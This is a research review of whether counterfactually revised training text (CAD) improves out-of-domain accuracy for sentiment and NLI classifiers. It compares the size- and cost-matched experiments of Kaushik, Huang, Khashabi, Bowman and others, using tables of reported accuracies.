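# Does Counterfactually Revised Training Text Improve Out-of-Domain Accuracy? The Size-Matched Replications

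## Counterfactually revised text and how its benefit is measured

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data for text classifiers that combines ordinary labelled examples with copies that people have edited, as lightly as possible, until a different label fits. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, built two such collections, one from film reviews and one from pairs of sentences, and paid crowdworkers to do the editing. They hoped that a classifier trained on both versions of a text would rely less on coincidental patterns and so be more accurate on text from other sources. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether it is. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared the augmented data with and which tests they used.

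In this report, a seed example is an original example, and a revised example is a seed that a person has edited to fit another label.

### Spurious and robust features

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. A linear classifier does this by giving each word a weight and adding up the weights, so it is easy to see which words count most. When Kaushik and colleagues trained such classifiers on film reviews, "horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" among the strongest signs of a positive one. Neither word expresses an opinion, but reviews containing "horror" happened to be negative more often than not. That pattern doesn't help a classifier judge gift card reviews, whereas "awful" has the same meaning in those reviews as in film reviews.

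The other task is natural language inference (NLI). The classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The best-known accidental pattern in NLI data involves negation. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied collections in which crowdworkers had read a premise and written hypotheses to fit requested labels. When asked for a false hypothesis, many workers took the shortcut of negating something. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." As a result, words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction. On one collection, a simple classifier given only the hypotheses chose the right label 67%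 of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

"Horror" and "nobody" are spurious features in these data, meaning that they predict the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. A robust feature has a relation to the label that holds across domains. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, make a similar distinction and add that robust features are hard to define in real text because they usually depend on what the text means.

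Under this definition, a spurious association can still hold in a new domain. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews, which might fail for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks. A classifier can therefore rely on a spurious feature and lose no accuracy if the new domain is close enough to the old one.

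### What a minimal edit does to an association

One of the film reviews in the 2019 collection contained the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and a rating of 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, and left the rest alone. "Sports movie" now occurs once under each label, negative and positive.

Suppose 100 seed reviews in a training set contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are negative. Editors have no reason to change the word, because doing so would not change the verdict. Each of the 70 negative reviews gains a positive revision and each of the 30 positive reviews gains a negative one, so "horror" appears in 100 reviews of each kind and no longer predicts the label. By contrast, editors delete "awful" when they make a review positive and may well insert it when they make one negative, so its link with the negative label survives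 or gets stronger. In their 2020 paper, Kaushik and colleagues compare this editing to an experimental intervention, because the editor changes the part of the text that determines the label and holds everything else fixed, though they concede that the analogy is speculative.

The argument is less simple for NLI, because an editor can revise either sentence. For example, the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entails the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool". An editor changed only the premise, to "A woman is reading something about scissors", which made the pair a contradiction. With a further edit to make the pair neutral, the same hypothesis appears under all three labels, so no word in it, including a negation, can predict the label.

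Edits to the hypothesis offer no such guarantee. Another premise in the collection describes an older man with glasses, and the original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. The editor produced an entailment by writing "The man wears glasses". This removed "no" along with the contradiction label, so the two are at least as strongly associated as before. Unlike "horror", which is irrelevant to whether a film is good, "no" changes what a sentence means, so an editor looking for a small change will often add or remove it.

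This is one reason researchers sort revisions by edit type. Joshi and He use six types: changing a negation, changing a number or quantifier ("many" to "three"), swapping a word for another of the same part of speech ("swimming" to "running"), inserting words, deleting words, and replacing a short phrase.

### Where the text comes from

The sentence pairs start from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 pairs introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Nearly all the premises are captions of photographs. Workers saw the caption without the photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave as examples "There are animals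 outdoors" (true), a sentence about puppies chasing a stick (possibly true) and one about pets sitting on a couch (false).

Classifiers trained on SNLI are usually tested out of domain, meaning on the same task with text from a different source, using the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took its premises from ten sources: face-to-face conversations, telephone calls, government documents, fundraising letters, the 9/11 Commission's report, academic-press non-fiction, *Slate* articles, travel guides, short posts on linguistics, and fiction. MNLI contains plenty about time, belief and obligation, while SNLI contains little because its premises are captions describing visible scenes. MNLI's test data are split into a "matched" half, from the five sources also used for its training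 pairs, and a "mismatched" half, from the other five. The split hardly matters for a classifier trained on SNLI, because all ten sources are new to it.

For sentiment, the seeds come from IMDb, the film website. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, gathered 50,000 labelled reviews, half positive and half negative. A score of 4 or less out of 10 makes a review negative and a score of 7 or more makes it positive; they left out everything in between. The first CAD experiments tested sentiment classifiers on three other sources:

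- Amazon reviews of beauty products, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software, from the collection of Ni, Li and McAuley (2019), in *Justifying Recommendations using Distantly-Labeled Reviews and Fine-Grained Aspects*.
- Yelp reviews, from a dataset the company released for a research challenge.
- Tweets, from a shared task that Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2019), in *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, describe. The CAD experiments used the development data, since the test data were not public.

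The tweets differ most from film reviews. They are short, and their labels come from annotators who read them, whereas an IMDb label comes from the score the reviewer gave. In the 2019 experiments, the test sets for all three sources had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a classifier that always chose the more common label would have scored above 50%. Kaushik and colleagues used evenly split test sets in their 2020 follow-up.

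### Stress tests

MNLI uses different source text, but crowdworkers also wrote its hypotheses, under nearly the same instructions and with similar habits. Gururangan and colleagues found that "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction in MNLI too, and their hypothesis-only classifier scored above 50% on it. A classifier could therefore keep its negation shortcut on MNLI and even score higher because of it. A stress test is a test set built to expose one known weakness like this.

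Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) automatically generated six categories of test examples in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. For the negation category, they added "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis in every pair in MNLI's development set. The phrase is always true, so it introduces a "not" without changing the correct label. A sentence encoder that scored 74% on the ordinary pairs scored about 40% on these. The word-overlap category adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis instead, and the length category adds that phrase five times after the premise. Two other categories require some reasoning about antonyms ("I love the Cinderella story" against "I hate the Cinderella story") and quantities. The last introduces spelling errors.

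The diagnostic set in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark for language understanding, is smaller and made by hand. Wang and colleagues edited naturally occurring sentences into pairs and labelled each pair in both directions, which gave 1,100 examples. For instance, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" neither entails nor contradicts "I have never seen a hummingbird", but the second sentence entails the first. The examples cover word meaning, sentence structure, logic and background knowledge. The score is a correlation coefficient, with about 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Human experts averaged 0.80. Wang and colleagues intended the set for comparing models and warned against using it to measure general performance.

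HANS, the third of these sets, tests whether models assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated 30,000 pairs from templates. The pairs cover three versions of the assumption, in which a premise entails any rearrangement of its words, any unbroken stretch of them, or any complete grammatical unit within it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", though every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. HANS merges contradiction and neutral into one label, so chance accuracy is 50%. The models McCoy and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on the half of the examples where the assumption gives the right answer, but most of their scores on the other half were under 10%.

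Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the main size-matched experiment on NLI in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They used the other two sets but dropped HANS because their models stayed below 3% on it. With every model near zero, HANS could not have distinguished one kind of training data from another. The 3% figure presumably refers to the misleading half of HANS, since answering "entailment" every time earns 50% overall.

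### Baselines and tests

The accuracy of a model trained on an augmented set is hard to interpret without a comparison with a model trained on a second set, and researchers have chosen that second set in different ways.

The simplest baseline is a model trained on the seeds alone. A gain over it shows that adding the revisions was better than adding nothing, which is a weak test because extra labelled data of almost any kind tends to help.

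A size-matched baseline is a model trained on as many ordinary examples as the augmented set contains in total. Comparing against it tests whether a revised example helps a classifier more than another ordinary one would. The film-review collection has about 1,700 training seeds and one revision of each, so its size-matched baseline uses 3,400 unedited reviews. In the NLI collection, each seed has four revisions, for a total of 8,300 pairs.

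A cost-matched comparison keeps the budget fixed and lets the sizes of the training sets differ. If revising an example costs as much as collecting a new one, this is the same as a size-matched comparison. If revising costs half as much, 1,000 seed examples and their 1,000 revisions should be compared with 1,500 ordinary examples.

The choice of test set matters as much. Held-out examples from the same source as the seeds measure accuracy on the original distribution, and an out-of-domain test measures accuracy on text from elsewhere. A revised test set, made of held-out examples that people have edited by the same procedure as the revised training examples, is the hardest of the three to interpret. A classifier that relies on "horror" will make mistakes on it, so it does help to detect that reliance. But the augmented classifier has also been trained on this kind of text, and the classifiers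 it is compared with have not. Revised reviews also differ enough from originals that when Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to tell them apart, it was right 77% of the time. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a paper on machine-written revisions, suggests that classifiers trained on human edits may have done best on human-edited tests because the training and test texts resembled each other.

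The following accuracies are invented for a case with 1,000 seed reviews, each revised once, where a revision costs half as much as a new review.

| Training set | Original distribution | Revised test set | Out-of-domain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seeds | 84% | 60% | 74% |
| 1,000 seeds and 1,000 revisions | 85% | 88% | 78% |
| 1,500 ordinary reviews (cost-matched) | 86% | 62% | 76% |
| 2,000 ordinary reviews (size-matched) | 87% | 63% | 78% |

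Out-of-domain accuracy is four points higher with the augmented set than with the seeds alone, but no higher than with the size-matched baseline. Compared with that baseline, training on the revisions gives accuracy two points lower on the original distribution and 25 points higher on the revised test set. The same table can therefore support both "counterfactual augmentation helps" and "does not help", depending on the comparison. The cost-matched row shows a two-point gain out of domain, but only at the assumed price. If a revision costs as much as a new review, the same money buys 2,000 ordinary reviews and the gain disappears.

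## 2019 to early 2020: the original experiments and their controls

Kaushik and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in September 2019 and a revised version in February 2020, for that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. The first version compared accuracy on original text with accuracy on revised text for both tasks, but had no out-of-domain test. The February version added out-of-domain tests on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, for sentiment only.

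### Collecting the revisions

The editors came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They had to live in the United States and have completed at least 500 jobs, with an approval rate above 97%. In all, 713 people took part, and the final collections contain edits by 518 of them.

For sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues dropped the longest fifth of the IMDb training reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review. Given the text and a new label, they had to make a few changes so that the review stayed coherent and matched the new label. They were also told not to "change any portions of the passage unnecessarily." Over four weeks the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the other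 2,440, the researchers picked one revision at random, then divided the pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

When two workers revised the same review, they often changed different parts of it. On average, both changed 25.5% of the word positions that either changed. This overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest reviews. Some workers swapped adjectives, while others put scare quotes around the praise or turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic". The training set therefore contains one of many possible light edits of each review.

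For NLI, the researchers sampled 2,500 pairs from SNLI with equal numbers of each label. Some workers rewrote the hypothesis and left the premise alone, once for each of the two other labels. Others did the same with the premise. Three more workers then judged every revised pair. When they agreed, the researchers accepted their judgment, and otherwise they checked the pair themselves. They kept an original pair only if all four of its revisions passed, which removed about 9% of the data. The training set has 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 revisions, or 8,330 pairs in total.

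### Sentiment: size was already under control

The table gives percentage accuracies for two of the models. The Bi-LSTM, a neural network that reads text in both directions, learned only from the training reviews, whereas BERT was already pretrained.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original test | Bi-LSTM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
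| 1,707 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original and revised | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

A Bi-LSTM trained on the original reviews was almost 24 percentage points less accurate on revised reviews, where its accuracy was close to chance. A linear classifier did about as badly, falling from 80% to 51%. BERT's accuracy fell by only 5 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggested this was because pretraining had exposed BERT to more text, in which the film-review patterns may not have held.

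They also checked how well the unedited parts of a review predict its label. They deleted every passage an editor had changed from the training reviews, trained on what remained and tested on intact reviews. Three of the models, including the Bi-LSTM, still scored between 58% and 60%. The signal is weak, but it comes from text the editors thought irrelevant to the label.

Some of the gain on revised reviews comes from having more training data. Doubling the number of original training reviews raised BERT's accuracy on the revised test from 82.2% to 86.1%, while adding revisions instead raised it to 95.1%. Compared with the size-matched baseline, the revisions added 9 points for BERT and more than 32 for the Bi-LSTM. On original reviews, BERT did slightly worse with the augmented set and the Bi-LSTM slightly better. BERT's 1.7-point loss is only about eight of the 488 test reviews, so I wouldn't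 read much into either difference.

BERT trained on a much larger set of 19,000 ordinary reviews reached 88.3% on the revised test, still well below the augmented model.

These scores are all affected by the problem with revised test sets, since only one of the two models had trained on edited text. The out-of-domain tests avoid this problem. Kaushik and colleagues again compared training on 3,400 original and revised reviews with training on 3,400 original ones. BERT was more accurate when trained on the augmented set, by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. ELMo, an older pretrained model that supplies word representations to a classifier, did slightly worse on Amazon reviews with the augmented set.

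Extra training examples can't explain BERT's out-of-domain gains, because both training sets had about 3,400 reviews. If anything, the baseline's text was more varied, since its reviews were all different, while the revised set had 1,707 reviews and a lightly edited copy of each. The gains were about half the 9 points that BERT gained on the revised test, which suggests that test overstates the benefit elsewhere by roughly a factor of two.

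### Natural language inference: better on edits, worse on SNLI

For NLI, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on seven training sets and tested it on SNLI pairs and on both kinds of revision. Accuracies are percentages.

| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis | All revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| 3,332 with revised premise | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
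| 3,332 with revised hypothesis | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 | 57.2 |
| 6,664 revised, both kinds | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 | 66.2 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

When each training set had 8,300 pairs, the model trained on the augmented set scored 67.1% on revised pairs, compared with 55.4% for the model trained on ordinary SNLI. On original pairs, the augmented model scored 73.5% and the ordinary one 77.8%. The augmented model's 11.7-point advantage on revised pairs came mostly from revised premises, where it led by 20 points. It led by 3.5 points on revised hypotheses, where a model trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs beat both.

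Training on one kind of edit also did not carry over to the other. After training on 3,332 pairs with revised premises, BERT scored 50.1% on revised hypotheses, below the 59.5% it reached with half as many ordinary pairs. This is a reason to be cautious about expecting the benefit to extend to unedited text.

The risk that a classifier could pick up on the style of the edited sentences is less of a worry for the revised test here than it was for film reviews. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original pairs from revised ones, its accuracy was within about three points of what it would get by always guessing the more common class, so the edited sentences apparently have no strong style of their own.

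The large gap on revised premises has a simpler source, which shows up in a second experiment. The researchers trained a Bi-LSTM on hypotheses alone, without the premises:

| Training hypotheses | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 6,664 revised | 32.4 | 35.1 | 33.4 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
| 8,300 original | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
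| 500,000 original | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |

The scores fall far below chance because of how the test set is built. In the revised-premise set, each hypothesis appears twice, once with each of the two labels the original pair did not have. Such a classifier cannot see the premise, so it gives the same answer both times as it gave for the original pair. If that answer was right for the original pair, it is now wrong both times, and if it was wrong, it is now right once. A classifier that is right on a fraction *a* of the original pairs therefore has an accuracy of (1 − *a*)/2 on revised premises. For *a* = 0.69 this is 15.5%, and the measured figure was 15.4%.

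The better a hypothesis-only shortcut works on SNLI, the lower it scores on revised premises. The revised set is therefore good at detecting the shortcut but poor at predicting accuracy on MNLI, where the shortcut still works to some extent.

Training on the augmented set weakened the shortcut, from 60.2% to 44.0% on original pairs, but did not remove it. Kaushik and colleagues attributed what was left mainly to the original pairs, because the classifier fell to 32.4% when they trained it on revisions only. The make-up of the set suggests a different explanation. Each original hypothesis appears under all three labels and so cannot favour any of them, which means the remaining signal has to come from the revised hypotheses. Without the original pairs, each original hypothesis appears only under the two labels it does not have in those pairs, which would work against that signal and could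 cancel it. This explanation is consistent with the paper's appendix, which lists "no" among the ten words that editors inserted most often when they turned a hypothesis into a contradiction.

### The missing out-of-domain test for NLI

Every NLI score above comes from SNLI pairs or edited SNLI pairs. Kaushik and colleagues did not test the augmented NLI models on MNLI or any other source, in the main text or the appendix. Their results could support a guess in either direction about out-of-domain accuracy. The augmented model relied less on the hypothesis alone, which might help on other datasets, but it was also 4.3 points worse at the ordinary task.

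Readers could still think that Kaushik and colleagues had shown an out-of-domain gain for NLI, partly because of the word "domain". In the published abstract, they wrote that models trained on the combined data come "just shy of those specialized to either domain", where the two domains are original text and revised text. They made no claim there about other sources. They also weakened the 2019 abstract's claim about spurious patterns, describing the combined models as "less sensitive" to genre rather than "insensitive".

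The 2019 conclusion was bolder. Kaushik and colleagues saw promise of classifiers that hold up better when spurious associations fail "out of sample", and wrote that their methods "appear useful" for both tasks. They did not yet have out-of-domain results for either task.

In the abstract of their October 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues summarised the earlier finding as better out-of-domain generalization, without naming a task. In the body, they named only tweets, Amazon reviews and Yelp reviews. They also reported MNLI scores for BERT models trained on ordinary SNLI pairs in which they had replaced some words with random ones. Replacing all the words that people had marked as reasons for the label cut accuracy on the matched half of MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, while replacing all the other words cut it to 70.8%. This suggests that most of what transfers to MNLI is learned from the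 marked words, but it does not test whether adding revised pairs improves accuracy.

Huang and colleagues wrote that the original work aimed to build more robust classifiers, and that it differed from their own study in having no out-of-domain NLI tests. Joshi and He presented the later negative results as a gap between theory and observation, and wrote that a model trained on counterfactual edits "is expected to learn to disentangle" spurious and robust features. A failure on MNLI would count against that expectation, but it would not contradict an earlier result, because no MNLI gain had been published.

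### What the experiments left uncontrolled

Kaushik and colleagues reported one accuracy for each combination of model and training set, with no repeated runs and no second sample of ordinary examples for the baseline. Results from fine-tuning on small sets can vary considerably between runs. When Joshi and He later trained RoBERTa, a more heavily pretrained successor to BERT, five times on each of several sets of 1,400 NLI examples, the standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 5.3 points. Those sets were smaller and the task was different, so the figures don't transfer directly to the sentiment models, but gains of 4 or 5 points from single runs deserve some caution. If the same two trained BERT models produced the Amazon, Twitter and Yelp comparisons, agreement across the three is weaker evidence than agreement across separate runs, because one poor baseline run would lower all three baseline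 scores.

Unequal numbers of positive and negative texts in the out-of-domain sets also complicate the comparison. On a test set that is 70% positive, a model that is right on 90% of positive texts and 60% of negative ones scores 81%, while a model with those two rates reversed scores 69%. Both would score 75% on an evenly split set. Part of a gain could therefore come from a shift towards predicting the more common label. Kaushik and colleagues addressed this possibility by rerunning the comparison on balanced sets.

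BERT, in its smaller "base" size, was also the strongest model they tried. It dropped so much less than the Bi-LSTM on revised reviews that a better pretrained model might have had little to gain from the revisions. The out-of-domain results don't settle this, since BERT gained on Amazon but ELMo, the weaker pretrained model, did not.

It is also unclear whether a revision has to appear alongside its original. The argument about "horror" relies on the word occurring equally often under both labels, which pairing guarantees. But revisions of a different set of reviews might balance the word nearly as well on average, and would add more varied text. A direct test would combine 1,700 original reviews with revisions of 1,700 others, and Kaushik and colleagues did not run one. They trained their models on originals and revisions as separate examples, with nothing to link them. *Learning What Makes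 a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) introduced a training method that does use the link. It penalizes the network when the input direction that most changes its output doesn't line up with the difference between an example and its counterfactual. Because this changes the training method as well as the data, it can't show what pairing contributes to ordinary training.

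Finally, the baselines matched the number of examples but not their cost. Kaushik and colleagues recorded how long the workers took and what they earned, but did not work out how much ordinary data the same money would have bought. It could have bought a great deal of film review data, because IMDb reviews need no annotator. A new NLI pair does need someone to write it, so for NLI the comparison depends on whether editing a sentence is cheaper than writing one.

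## 2020: comparing training sets that cost the same

If a revised example helps a classifier as much as a new one but costs half as much, revising is the better use of a budget. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *Natural Perturbation for Robust Question Answering*, compared edited and unedited questions on equal budgets and found that editing was worthwhile when edits were cheap enough. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had annotators write NLI examples either from scratch or by editing supplied text, and found that editing saved no time.

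### Editing yes/no questions

Khashabi and colleagues started from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions that each come with a passage containing the answer. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built it from questions that people had asked of their own accord.

Crowdworkers saw a question, its passage and its answer, and edited the question to flip the answer. They could add or remove up to four words. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" (no) became "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" (yes). Three workers then answered each new question, and the researchers dropped questions that had no clear majority answer or could not be answered from the passage. A second round checked that each question made sense without the other versions. Some edits left the answer unchanged, and the researchers kept them, so the collection is not strictly CAD. It has 17,323 questions,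 built from about 4,000 seed questions.

The workers also used a model as a guide, editing until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the correct answer. The model did not have to answer wrongly, and not every question in the final set is hard for it. The edits therefore targeted RoBERTa's weaknesses, and the researchers then trained RoBERTa on the edited questions. The editors that Kaushik and colleagues hired had no such guidance, so results from these questions may overstate how much edits like theirs help.

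### The cost ratio

Let a new question cost one unit, and let *r* be the price of an edit as a fraction of that. Khashabi and colleagues call *r* the cost ratio. A cluster of *c* questions, meaning a seed and its *c* − 1 revisions, costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*. With *C* clusters, the budget is

*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

and the training set has *c* × *C* questions. Their main experiment used a budget of 1,500 and clusters of four. At *r* = 0.33, a cluster costs 1 + 3 × 0.33 = 1.99 units, so the budget buys about 754 clusters.

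| Cost ratio | Cost of a cluster of four | Clusters | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1,154 | 4,615 |
| 0.33 | 1.99 | 754 | 3,015 |
| 0.6 | 2.80 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1.0 | 4.00 | 375 | 1,500 |

The same budget buys 1,500 unedited questions whatever *r* is. The two sets in the bottom row are therefore also the same size, while in the 0.33 row the edited set is twice as big as the unedited one.

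### What the budget bought

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, the larger of the two standard versions, and averaged each result over five random samples of the training data. They tested it on BoolQ's own test questions and two other sets. The out-of-domain test was 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension collection with text from other sources. The other set was 339 BoolQ questions from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which researchers who knew the dataset had edited by hand, without using models. This set works much like a revised test set, except that different people edited the test and training questions.

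At a cost ratio of 0.33, training on clusters raised accuracy by about 5% on MultiRC and 10% on the expert edits. The clusters still had an advantage at 0.6, but at 1.0 the two kinds of training set did about equally well. In a second experiment at a ratio of 1.0, with 3,700 questions in every training set, accuracy was about the same whether the questions came singly or in clusters of two, three or four.

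The simplest explanation is that an edited question helped about as much as a new one, and the gain at 0.33 came from having 3,000 questions instead of 1,500. These budget experiments give no evidence that a revision improves out-of-domain accuracy more than a new question would.

The tests are also small. A difference of five percentage points on MultiRC is 13 of 260 questions. Averaging over five training samples reduces the random variation from the choice of training data, but not from the choice of test questions. The 339 expert-edited questions come from only 70 originals, so they provide less information than 339 independent questions would.

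An appendix to the same paper compares the training sets at full size, and the results are less favorable to the edits. Joshi and He count 9,427 training questions in BoolQ. The edited collection has 9,727, made from 2,408 seeds. Accuracies are percentages.

| RoBERTa trained on | BoolQ | MultiRC | Expert-edited BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 76.5 | 71.1 |
| Edited collection, seeds included | 78.6 | 70.3 | 69.3 |
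| Both together | 85.5 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| Always the most common answer | 62.2 | 63.4 | 50.7 |

Here the two training sets are almost the same size, and training on the edited one gives worse results on all three tests, including the expert edits, where it should help most. Training on both sets gives the best results on MultiRC and the expert edits, but the combined set is nearly twice as large, and there was no equally large set of ordinary questions to compare it with.

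The reason clusters match the baseline at 3,700 questions but do worse at 9,700 is unclear. Edits may help less as a collection grows. The baseline may also have been weaker in the budget experiments, where the researchers built the "unedited" sets by drawing one question per cluster from the edited collection. They don't say that it had to be the seed, so the baseline may have included edits. The budget experiments also held the mix of yes and no answers constant, unlike the full-size comparison.

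### A success or a caution

Khashabi and colleagues presented their work as a success. They concluded that training on edits is more effective when edits are "moderately cheaper" than new questions, and the published title begins "More Bang for Your Buck". Later in 2020, Huang and colleagues introduced their SNLI replication and cited the same study for the finding that augmentation brings little benefit once size and cost are controlled for. Joshi and He, who also reused the BoolQ edits, wrote that edits help only when they are "much cheaper" to create, and cited Bowman and colleagues as evidence that edits are not that much cheaper.

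The phrase "much cheaper" is too strong, since the gains were present at a cost ratio of 0.6. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which value of *r* to assume. Edits are the better purchase if each costs a third as much as a new question (*r* = 0.33), but they offer no gain if the prices are equal (*r* = 1.0).

Suppose adding one revision improves accuracy as much as adding *v* new examples would. Revisions are then the better purchase whenever *v* is greater than *r*. The budget experiments suggest that *v* is close to 1 for small collections of BoolQ questions, and the full-size comparison suggests that it is lower for large ones. Neither measures *v* for NLI, where the text, the kind of edit and the editing instructions are all different.

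### Starting from text instead of a blank box

Bowman and colleagues wanted to improve on the procedure behind MNLI. They collected five training sets of 8,500 examples, all with premises from English Wikipedia. The baseline set followed that procedure, with a blank box for each of the three labels. Two others gave annotators something to edit:

- In one, each box already held a copy of the premise.
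- In the other, each box held a different Wikipedia sentence that a search program had picked for its similarity to the premise. The two sentences had to share a subject, and the program preferred those with the most words and names in common.

The remaining two protocols involved no editing. One used whole paragraphs as premises. In the other, annotators saw two similar premises and had to write one sentence that was true only of the first and another that was false only of the first. That protocol produced no neutral examples.

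The researchers hoped that editing would save typing. They also expected the three hypotheses for a premise to resemble one another, since all three started from the same text. This would make them somewhat like the minimal edits of Kaushik and colleagues.

The resemblance to CAD is loose, though. A CAD editor starts from a finished, labelled example. These annotators started from a sentence that had not been labelled as a hypothesis, and they could delete it and write something new. The starting text did not go into the training set as its own example, and nobody edited a premise. When the box holds a copy of the premise, a light edit keeps the hypothesis close to that premise rather than to an earlier example, as a CAD edit would. So the experiment is good evidence about whether editing is faster than writing, but weaker evidence about whether label-flipping edits make good training data.

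The editing protocols took about as long as the baseline. Annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per prompt under all five protocols. A prompt yields three sentence pairs in the baseline and in both editing protocols, so each pair took between 1 and 1.3 minutes. The annotators were 19 professionals, about ten to a protocol, and many worked on several protocols in turn. The baseline came first, so they had more practice and feedback by the time they were editing, which, if anything, should have favoured the editing protocols.

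### Fewer artifacts, no better transfer

The pre-filled text did reduce the accidental patterns. In the baseline set, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. When the box was pre-filled with the premise, none of the four words most closely tied to a label was a negation word.

To test the training sets, Bowman and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large on the hypotheses alone, and on whole pairs for the MNLI and GLUE diagnostic tests. For transfer, they trained a model on one of the NLI sets, trained it further on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, and averaged the scores. SuperGLUE is a language benchmark that includes question answering, word meaning and reasoning about causes. They repeated the transfer test with XLNet, a pretrained model of a different design. In the table, the hypothesis-only and MNLI columns are percentage accuracies, and the diagnostic score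 is the correlation coefficient times 100.

| What annotators had | Hypothesis only | MNLI | GLUE diagnostic | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank boxes (baseline) | 57.9 | 81.5 | 40.5 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Copy of the premise | 40.4 | 79.8 | 35.5 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.6 | 33.9 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3 | 78.2 | 31.7 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
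| No NLI training | – | – | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |

A hypothesis-only classifier scored 57.9% on the baseline's own validation data, the highest score of the four sets, and 40.4% on the copied-premise set's, not far above chance for three labels. Yet the baseline transferred best with both models, so reducing artifacts did not improve transfer.

Results were mixed on MNLI, the closest of these to the out-of-domain tests in the CAD experiments. Copying the premise lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and supplying a similar sentence raised it by 1.1. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on the baseline and similar-sentence sets were right on 52.2% and 50.7% of MNLI, but the one trained on the copied-premise set was right on only 39.4%. The editing protocol that did well on MNLI was therefore the one whose leftover artifacts still helped predict labels there. This could explain the small differences on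 MNLI, but not the baseline's lead of 5 to 7 points on the handmade diagnostic set.

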